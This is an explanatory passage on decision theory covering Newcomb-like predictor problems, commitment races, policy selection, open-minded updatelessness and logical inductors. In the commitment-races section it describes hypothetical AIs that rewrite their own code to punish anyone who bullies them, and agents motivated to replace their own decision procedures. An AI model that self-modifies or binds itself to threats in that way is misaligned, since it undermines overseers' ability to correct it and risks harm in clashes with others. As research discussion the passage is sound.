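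After step 1, the chooser is in the same position as someone facing Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it always does. EDT now does too, because the choice no longer provides evidence about anything the chooser doesn't already know. UDT judges plans before taking observations into account, but that doesn't help here, because the forecast reaches the chooser through calculation instead of observation, and proof-searching versions of UDT act on every theorem they find.

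The predictor's forecast is correct. A chooser that knows the forecast could make it wrong, as Scriven's contrarian would, but this chooser only wants money. Once it has worked out that the opaque box is empty, it takes both boxes, because taking the opaque box alone would win nothing.

### Swapping the proof systems

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire gave two formal cases that differ only in which party has which powers. One party uses Peano arithmetic and can search through proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only through proofs of up to N symbols. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

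In both cases, the agent searches through the outcomes from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

Suppose first that the agent has ZFC and the limit, while the predictor has Peano arithmetic and no limit.

1. The agent's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by tracing its whole run. The predictor eventually finds a proof of the agent's choice.
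2. ZFC can prove that such a trace must exist, and that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. It therefore proves that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box.
3. So ZFC proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000".
4. There is no proof that either act pays $1,001,000, because the agent would take that act and fail to get the money. For the same reason, there is no proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000.
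5. The agent therefore acts on the proof in step 3, takes one box and gets the million.

The proof in step 3 needs only about log N symbols, because it refers to the agent's search without going through its steps. The trace is vastly longer, since writing out a program's memory after every step can take a number of symbols that grows with the square of the running time. But only the predictor has to find the trace, and its search has no limit.

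Now swap the two systems, so that the agent has Peano arithmetic and no limit, while the predictor has ZFC and the limit.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can trace it, and the agent can prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It looks for this payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, since it would act on such a proof and be disappointed. It takes both boxes again.
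4. ZFC can carry out steps 1 to 3 in a proof much shorter than N symbols. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs of up to N symbols | Peano arithmetic, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs of up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The swap exchanges both the axioms and the lengths of the searches, so we have to change one at a time to see which loses the agent the million. If the agent in the second case also has ZFC, or any stronger sound system, it can still trace the predictor's run, so it still takes both boxes. If the predictor has only Peano arithmetic, with the same limit, it may fail to prove what the agent will do, in which case it leaves the box empty by default and the agent still gets $1,000. So the agent loses the million because its search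 is long enough to reveal the forecast.

Strong axioms help the party with the shorter search. That party can't follow the other program's run, so it needs a general argument, and in both cases the argument relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own soundness. With those axioms alone, the agent in the first case could not rule out that the predictor would come across a proof of something false before reaching the trace. (Neither case covers a predictor exactly as strong as the agent.)

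### Doubts about the predictor and about the problem

An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so in the second case it has no proof that the predictor's reasoning can be trusted. Perhaps it is therefore right to take both boxes, but this doubt should leave it unsure what it would get by taking one. Instead, it proves that one box would pay $0 and finds no proof that one box would pay $1,000,000. Demski made a similar complaint about the agent at the bridge, which had grounds for doubt and ended up certain. The doubt also does not explain the choice, because an agent with axioms strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent would take both boxes too.

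A causal theorist can defend the proof by pointing out that the box is empty by then, so taking it alone would pay nothing. This is the usual defense of two-boxing, and it does not increase the amount the agent receives.

One might also object that the problem is unfair. Any sensible theory does badly in a game that rewards players for picking the alphabetically first option, and nobody counts that against the theory. Agent simulates predictor is less arbitrary, because the predictor decides whether to offer the million based only on which boxes it expects the agent to take. Still, its forecast depends on what it can prove, so two programs that both take one box may get different payoffs. A program that just prints "one box" gets the million, while one that gives the same answer after a calculation the predictor can't follow may get nothing.

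The payoff therefore depends partly on how easy the agent is to predict. That seems reasonable to test, since people face it too. A bank may refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it because nobody can understand their accounts. The objection still shows that an agent can't always do well here just by improving its final choice, because it also has to reach that choice in a way the predictor can follow.

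### A demand for nine dollars out of ten

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev's post in which the weaker player has something to gain from the stronger player's loss, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

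The human doesn't know how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore expects the agent to foresee any number and adapt to it, and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Writing 10 would have been risky for the human, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

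Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent in this way. They compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage", though the human doesn't have to choose first. The human's number influences the agent's choice because the agent can calculate it, but the human can't calculate the agent's number and so isn't influenced by it.

The agent might do better with a fixed policy, such as writing 5 whatever it foresees, but that depends on whether the policy affects the human's number.

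| Agent's policy | Human who writes 9 regardless | Human who foresees the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the human's number | Human $9, agent $1 | Human $9, agent $1 |
| Always write 5 | Nothing for either | $5 each |

If the agent thinks that the human foresees its policy with probability *f*, always writing 5 is worth 5*f* dollars. Adapting is worth $1, so the fixed policy is better when *f* is above 1/5. But always writing 9 is worth even more, 9*f* dollars, because a human who foresaw that policy would write 1. The same reasoning therefore supports both refusing unfair demands and making them. If both players follow it, both write 9 and neither gets anything.

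### Racing to commit before thinking

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general form of this trouble for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, unless it has a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees this and does best by swerving.

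An agent can discover another's commitment by watching, by simulating the other agent, or by thinking hard about the game. Further thought might therefore reveal a commitment that the agent would do best to yield to. An agent that commits before having that thought will not yield, and others who work this out may yield to it instead. Kokotajlo concludes that such agents are collectively better off if they all learn more before committing, but that each has an incentive to commit sooner.

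Commitments made in ignorance may clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, then each alters itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which the sides gain in proportion to the most that each could hope for. When they meet many years later, neither can back down.

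To see how far apart these standards can be, suppose two players have $10 to share and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each player $5, because that split has the highest product of the two shares, 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.67 and the second $3.33, in proportion to the most each could get, $10 and $5. If each player insists on the standard that gives them more, their demands add up to $11.67.

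One objection is that a capable agent would see such a clash coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit applies before the agent has done the thinking that would make it capable. Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people can't bind themselves at will, whereas a program might do so by editing its own code, and a powerful program might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that any agent persuaded to commit now, before others do, would fall for so many similar arguments that it could never do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it, and describes the whole case as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

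An agent can avoid being pushed around by not simulating the other side until it has settled on a commitment, but this doesn't make the two sides' demands compatible. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, relied on delaying simulation in this way. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposed scheme might prevent disaster if both sides have already committed and their demands overlap slightly. Another proposal is a compulsory delay, after which each side confirms or withdraws its commitment in light of what the others have done, although the delay could set off new races.

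Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently arrived at one of the ideas behind UDT, argued that an updateless agent has no reason to fear learning anything, because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted (comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*). In the demand game, such an agent could find out about the 9 and still write 5.

Soto accepts this and restates the problem. The agent still has to decide which of its acts should depend on which discoveries. An act that depends on what the other side does can be a good response to it, but it also gives the other side a way to control the agent. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the agent's beliefs about whom it will meet, and it has to decide before it has finished thinking about them. Agents that start with different beliefs may settle on incompatible policies, even if they all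 follow UDT perfectly.

Greater intelligence may not solve this either. In Soto's example, a Go program that improves gets better at beating humans but no better at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more intelligent agents can find cleverer ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share. A solution therefore isn't guaranteed, though cooperation might still improve faster than cheating.

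### Choosing a policy early

When people first discussed agent simulates predictor, Nesov suggested that the agent might make up its mind quickly, with a small part of its resources, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, works out a version of this idea. It uses a logical inductor, a program that prices mathematical statements and improves its prices the longer it runs. The prices serve as probabilities. If the agent can run the inductor for a time n, it proceeds like this:

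1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n). One possible choice for f(n) is the logarithm of n.
2. Use these early probabilities to choose a policy. A policy is a program that receives the later probabilities and returns an act.
3. Run the inductor for the full time n, pass the results to the chosen policy, and take the act it returns.

Now and then the agent picks a policy at random instead, which gives it evidence about how well different policies do.

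In agent simulates predictor, the predictor can run for a time g(n) that is shorter than n but longer than f(n). Suppose n is a million steps, the predictor has a thousand, and f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2. The agent then chooses its policy after about 20 steps, and the predictor has ample time to repeat the choice. The agent doesn't know the forecast yet, but if its early probabilities are reasonable, it expects the forecast to match its policy. It chooses the policy "take one box, whatever I calculate later". When it later calculates the forecast, it still takes one box.

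The method recommends different policies for different predictors. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95 percent, which pays almost $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the best policy is to take one box every time.

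An agent that chooses its policy early can still use its later thinking. In the five-and-ten problem, a good policy is to take whichever bill the later probabilities favor. The agent disregards later results only where it expects, from its early probabilities, that using them would leave it worse off. By the same method, it refuses to pay the researcher who writes about a possible scandal, because refusing doesn't change the chance of a scandal.

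Troll Bridge still defeats the method, according to Demski. In the relevant version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as part of a random trial. An argument from Löb's theorem again leads the agent to conclude that crossing is bad. A slower-growing f only delays this, because f(n) eventually becomes large enough for the early stage to find the proof. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the argument works. Demski defended it but agreed that somebody should check it more thoroughly.

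### How early is early enough

The agent has to choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it has worked out the forecast and early enough for the predictor to follow the choice. There may be little or no time between these points. The twenty steps in the example are too few to learn anything useful. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm, an agent that thinks for 1,000 steps before choosing a policy needs a total budget of 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

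A faster-growing f reduces the budget needed for a given amount of early thought, but it makes the agent vulnerable to weaker predictors. If f(n) is the square root of n, a budget of a million steps allows 1,000 steps of early thought. A predictor limited to the cube root of n would have only 100 steps, too few to follow the agent's choice of policy, and the agent might have worked out the predictor's forecast before choosing a policy.

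Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and proves nothing about which f to use. The method's good results are about the limit as n grows, and a slow f delays them. In some problems, choosing a policy even at the earliest moment may be too late. Suppose an agent's creator examines its program and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Planting flowers is therefore the best policy if the agent chooses before it knows whether it exists. But it never gets to choose without that knowledge if its starting assumptions include facts about itself from which it can infer that it exists.

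Several readers proposed ways of finding the right moment. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and settle its response then. Demski replied that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it even to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could decide at a still earlier stage, after f(f(n)) steps, how to choose at the early stage. Soto, who had tried similar arrangements, answered that extra stages add protection against harmful knowledge but also leave more of the decision to a stage at which the agent knows very little.

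Soto went further and argued, in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, that no general solution exists. The agent has to take enough into account that its beliefs are not too crude, but stop before its knowledge becomes harmful. To know in advance where to stop, it would already have to know what it was going to learn. Soto seems right that no solution works in every possible environment, but an agent might still find good rules of thumb for a particular one. For example, it could spend the first part of its time on small practice problems and learn which kinds reward an early decision.

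Even if the agent chooses its policy at a good time, it can't reconsider that policy when it has learned more. The policy may include searching for better policies and copying what they would do, but nothing guarantees this. Demski wanted a method that would let the agent keep thinking about which policy to use without giving it a reason to replace the method itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses part of this problem by sketching conditions under which agents that maximize expected value, including several versions of UDT, keep their properties over time.

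### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may not even have imagined something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. If Alice dares and the predictor swerves, she gets 0. If she swerves after the predictor dares, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

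A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare regardless, and dares if it foresees that she will swerve in response. A crazy predictor always dares. Let p be the probability, before the game begins, that the predictor is crazy.

- If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10p.
- If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds dare, and she gets −1.

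Always daring is therefore better if p is below 1/10.

Now suppose Alice commits to always daring before it has occurred to her that crazy predictors exist. She expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and only then does she think of crazy predictors. A "closed-minded" agent sticks to its plan and risks a crash. An "open-minded" agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had it thought of them, and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability. If Alice settles on 1/2, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. She is still updateless in that she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about whether it is crazy.

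Alice's open-mindedness gives a normal predictor a way to exploit her. If it foresees that she will change her plan, it can deliberately dare so that she considers the possibility of a crazy predictor. She then swerves and gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no rule can both follow the plan that is best according to the agent's improved starting beliefs and rule out this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best plan and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

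A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé, Clifton and Kollin replied that the agent gives up no expected value when that value is calculated using the beliefs it now thinks it should have started with. This answers the objection only for an agent that trusts its new beliefs more than its old ones. Alice has good reason to trust her new beliefs more, since her old ones left out a possibility that turned out to matter.

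Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) opens with a counterfactual mugging that makes strict commitment look worse. The coin has landed heads, and the agent pays $100 because paying was the best plan before the toss. A week later, the predictor asks for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. The agent still calculates from its original beliefs, which make tails as likely as heads, so it pays again. If the requests continue every week, it will have paid $5,200 by the end of a year, even though it knew at each payment that the coin had landed heads.

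A commenter on Soto's post drew the line elsewhere, proposing that agents use everything they calculate and be updateless only about what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which removes much of the pressure behind commitment races. But it also uses the predictor's forecast once it has calculated it, so in agent simulates predictor it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

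## Choosing with probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

An agent that chooses a policy before it has finished calculating needs probabilities for statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, introduced the logical inductor, which assigns such probabilities. The inductor puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its prices day by day. A price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 percent.

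A traditional argument for the rules of probability uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. On this view, a bettor is rational if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. This standard is too demanding for a limited reasoner, because only a logically omniscient bettor is safe from every bookmaker. For example, someone who gives a probability of one half to "1591 is prime" will accept an even bet on it and lose to any bookmaker who knows that 43 × 37 = 1591. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker test, and the test for a logical inductor is weaker in two ways. It considers only bookmakers who calculate efficiently, and it allows the inductor to lose money to each of them as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

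### The criterion

The definition has three ingredients:

- A *deductive process* slowly publishes theorems. Each day's list is finite and contains all the earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n has every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
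- A *trader* decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices so far, including that day's. An efficient trader works out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in an order.

Most of a trader's shares are in sentences not yet proved or disproved, so the definition considers their value in every possible "world". A world labels each sentence true or false, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and labeling every theorem published so far true. Each world determines a net worth for the trader. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds still possible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

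Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 by then and gains another 50 cents every day afterwards. The trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

A simpler design would pay out only when a proof appears. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that its prices would then measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Valuing shares by worlds avoids this. Suppose that "X or Y" is provable but neither X nor Y is. A trader buys ten shares in X at 20 cents and ten in Y at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "X or Y" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader profits from two sentences that nobody will ever prove,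 and a logical inductor must adjust its prices for them.

### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by describing an algorithm:

1. List all efficient traders. The algorithm does this by pairing every program with every possible time limit. A program that misses its limit makes no trade that day.
2. Give each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any trade that might lose more than the budget.
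3. Combine all of them into one large trading firm. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), which keeps the firm's total possible loss to $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
4. Choose prices for the day at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The last step uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Since the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for a close enough approximation to these prices, at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Its total gain over all days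 is at most $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

The order of the traders in step 1 is arbitrary, so a designer can give most of the initial wealth to any trader and still get a logical inductor.

### What the prices learn

Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs of these theorems are far too long to find in time. The inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If the price kept falling well below $1, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares in these theorems and waiting for the proofs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process".

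For example, a very slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2, even though there is no general proof of this. The inductor learns to predict, by day n, that the output on input n will be one of these three, perhaps centuries before anyone could finish running the program. It may not be able to predict which one, but its prices for the three outputs add up to about $1.

An inductor also handles the bet on a remote digit of pi sensibly. If no method with resources like the inductor's can find a pattern in the binary digits at positions 10^n, the inductor's price on day n for "the digit at position 10^n is 1" approaches 0.5 as n grows. An agent that relied on such a price would take the sure payment of 0.6 over the bet.

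The prices also give the inductor degrees of confidence in Peano arithmetic, which the proof-searching agent at the troll's bridge lacked. For any computable function f, the inductor's price on day n for the statement that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches $1 as n grows. Its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1, since Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that statement.

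All these results concern the long run. Setting every price to zero on day 23 would not stop the market from being a logical inductor. No program can calculate in general how long to wait before the price of a theorem comes close to $1, because such a program could decide which sentences are provable. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it cannot direct its computation to a particular question. An agent that must choose on a particular day therefore has no guarantee that the prices it needs will be good by then.

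### A sentence about its own price

Because a program sets the prices, arithmetic can express a sentence that refers to its own price: "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." At 40 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and a share is worth nothing, so they should sell. The Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same structure, since its risky option pays only if the agent takes the other one.

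The continuity rule excludes a trader that buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more, because there is no price at which it would stop trading. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and does not trade at 50 cents. Another trader might make the whole change between 49.99 and 50.01 cents, but there would still be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

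*Logical Induction* proves that if each sentence states that its own price is below p, for any p between 0 and 1, the prices approach p. If p is 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. It looks about 80 percent likely to fall just below, because traders would buy if it looked more likely and sell if it looked less likely. The proportion of these sentences that are true also keeps returning to about 80 percent.

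The paper compares this to being questioned by a friend who can read your beliefs with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Being confident that the claim is true is a reason to become less confident, and doubting it is a reason to become more confident, so your probability ends up very near 80 percent.

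An ideal reasoner that knows its own probabilities, and assigns probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, cannot consistently assign a probability to the sentence, because 1 would make it false and 0 would make it true. The inductor avoids this contradiction because its traders respond to prices with only finite precision. Each sentence still has a definite truth value, which anyone can find after day n by computing that day's price to enough decimal places.

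### Bets on an act that the agent never takes

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that the obvious way of using the inductor's prices to choose without proofs can fail even in the five-and-ten problem. The agent faces the problem every day. Its payoff U is a tenth of the money it takes, so the $5 bill is worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1. Following EDT, the agent uses the prices to estimate its payoff conditional on taking each bill. It takes the $5 if the estimate for the $5 is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

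A conditional estimate comes from the ratio of two prices. If "the agent takes the $10" costs 20 cents and "the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1" costs 10 cents, the probability of a payoff of 1, given that the agent takes the $10, is one half. A trader who thinks this too high can sell one share in the second sentence and use the 10 cents to buy half a share in the first. There are three possible results:

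| What happens | Trader's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 | Nothing, because both kinds of share are worthless |
| Agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1 | Loses 50 cents |
| Agent takes the $10 and the payoff is not 1 | Gains 50 cents |

The combination is a conditional bet, which is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market:

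1. The trader uses its wealth to hold the estimate for the $5 bill near 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for the $10 bill near 0, which is wrong.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The trader's bets about the $5 bill were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about the $10 bill are void.
4. The trader still has its wealth the next day and does the same again.

Other traders may bet that the $10 bill pays 1, but their bets are void too, so they never earn enough to correct the estimate, and the agent takes the $5 forever. The market is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make money from a wrong estimate about an act that never happens.

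The spurious proof in the original five-and-ten problem survives for the same reason, since only taking the $10 would expose the error. *Logical Induction* had already listed questions about impossible cases as an open problem. In 1993, mathematicians could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has a proof, every statement follows from its denial. An inductor probably has reasonable conditional beliefs while such a question is open, but the paper could not guarantee this. An act that a deterministic agent will not take is an impossible case of this kind.

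Garrabrant showed only that some logical inductors behave this way. One commenter asked whether a wealthy, stubborn trader represents the real difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyze, so researchers often have to study the worst case, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones in very capable agents. The commenter had also suggested adding rich traders who bet that each act has at least a small probability. Eisenstat objected that conditional bets are void unless the act happens, so expecting the act is not enough to make the stubborn trader lose money.

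### What exploration repairs

The remaining option is for the agent to take each act now and then. Garrabrant's version of exploration adds two rules that override the comparison, for some small probability ε:

- If the market's probability of taking the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
- If the market's probability of taking the $10 is below ε, take the $10.

These rules are the chicken rule's counterpart for agents that use probabilities. They work without random numbers because of how inductors price self-referential sentences. While the agent prefers the $5, it takes the $10 exactly when the price of "the agent takes the $10" is below ε. That sentence is therefore true exactly when its own price is below ε, so its price settles near ε. The agent takes the $10 on roughly a fraction ε of days, and efficient traders cannot predict which ones.

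Each time it does, the bets about the $10 bill settle and the stubborn trader loses money to traders who expected a payoff of 1. The estimate eventually becomes accurate, and the agent then takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. The boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues also rely on testing, but learn from rewards instead of bets on sentences.

If ε is 0.001 and an agent makes 1,000 decisions, it has about a 63 percent chance of exploring a given bad act at least once, and some acts are too harmful to try even once. A smaller ε reduces this danger but slows learning.

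Garrabrant thought another problem was more serious. The agent can now take an act either because it looks best or because an exploration rule applies, and the same act can have different consequences in the two cases. The two cases may take different amounts of time, and other agents may be able to foresee the act in one but not the other.

### A predictor exactly as strong as the agent

Garrabrant shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the same market as the agent. Let A be the amount of money the agent takes, and P(A = 5) the market's probability that it takes the $5. The payoff is

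U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000.

Taking the $10 instead of the $5 adds 0.005. Being expected to take the $5 can add as much as 0.1. If exploration is very rare, the payoffs are approximately:

| What the agent usually does | Market's probability of $5 | Payoff from taking $5 | Payoff from taking $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | Near 1 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Takes the $10 | Near 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

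An agent that steadily takes the $5 earns about 0.105 a day, and one that steadily takes the $10 earns about 0.010. But the agent compares the payoffs within a row. The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same on those days as on any other. The agent therefore observes that the $10 pays 0.005 more, whatever it usually does. It ends up taking the $10 almost every time and earns less than a tenth of what it could have.

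The agent follows EDT but makes the choice CDT recommends, because exploration breaks the link between act and forecast that EDT relies on. This agrees with Hoang's result for a predictor that has the same data as the chooser. Without exploration, the agent could do better here by luck. If a wealthy trader kept the estimate for the $10 bill near zero, the agent would keep taking the $5 bill and so get 0.105 a day.

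A smaller ε would not help, since it makes the misleading observations rarer without changing what they show. A stronger predictor would. If the predictor can foresee the agent's exploration, it expects the $5 on exactly the days when the agent explores by taking it, and the agent observes a payoff of about 0.105 on those days. It then learns to take the $5. (Garrabrant's post has "10" at this point, apparently by mistake.)

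The same failure undermines cooperation. Suppose an exploring agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, and both begin by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent hasn't foreseen it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, so both end up with 1. FairBots avoid this because neither has to try defecting to find out what the other would do.

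### Is the approximation at fault?

In the comments on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Slepnev noted that an agent with a halting oracle can solve the five-and-ten problem even without the chicken rule. He concluded that at least the first obstacle seems to come from the approximation rather than the ideal theory. If so, that obstacle arises only because computation is limited.

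Eisenstat agreed that ideas from proof-based agents can repair the example. The repaired inductor gives a probability of 1 to everything already proved, and its prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays 1, so "the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is not 1" must have a price of zero. No trader, however wealthy, can then hold the conditional estimate for the $10 bill near 0.

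But Eisenstat pointed out that the example is only an illustration. The purpose of using an inductor is to make choices when the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions would yield and has to generalize from experience. The repair can't be applied in those cases, and Eisenstat expected that new ideas would be needed. Slepnev's diagnosis may well be right about the ideal agent, but it offers little help to an agent with limited computing power.

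Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* changes the market in a different way. It gives each trader a possible act as an input, so the market produces a separate set of prices for each act. The traders gain or lose according to their predictions for the act the agent took. Nothing tests their predictions for the other acts, and Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme would probably still produce spurious results.

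### A bit that the agent would rather not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even with a predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration. Each day the agent learns a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know the bit until much later. It can, however, work out exactly what the agent would do if somebody fed it either value. If b is 1, the agent receives a bonus that depends on the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if b had been 0. The payoff is

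U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 if b = 0)) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| Act if b = 0 | Act if b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| $5 | $10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| $10 | $5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

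The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. The exploring agent learns to take the $10 in both cases, because when b is 1 its act has no effect on what it would have done if b had been 0, and when b is 0 there is no bonus to gain. To follow the best policy, the agent would have to accept a small loss when b is 0 for the sake of a gain when b is 1, even though it knows that b is not 1. Counterfactual mugging requires the same kind of sacrifice.

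Garrabrant argued that such situations are common, although the example looks contrived. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets may benefit from behaving the same way whether or not they have one, even if it hurts them socially, and much of poker depends on this. The obstacle also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it would prefer to commit to taking the $5 if b is 0, so it has a reason to replace its own decision procedure.

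UDT solves the problem for an agent with an ordinary prior, which gives a probability to every combination of facts. The agent forms its later beliefs by conditioning this prior on what it observes, so it can always use the original prior to choose its policy.

A logical inductor has no such prior to return to. Its prices on day 1,000 come from a thousand days of trading, in which a single discovery may have moved many prices at once. Suppose the agent has just computed b, a remote digit of pi. To be updateless about b, the agent would have to work out what it would believe if it had done all its other thinking but not that computation. It could use an old list of prices, as it does when it selects a policy early, but it would lose everything else it has learned since.

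### Attempts to forget a computation

Garrabrant had hoped to solve this with universal inductors. According to *Universal Inductors*, these receive no theorems from a deductive process. The agent introduces axioms only by conditioning on them, so the inductor's prices before any conditioning seem to give the agent a prior after all.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the approach fails because the resulting agent is updateless about which logical theory is true, but not about its computations. Even when the agent treats the axioms of arithmetic as an open question, it can retain its earlier calculation that, if they hold, the digit of pi is 7.

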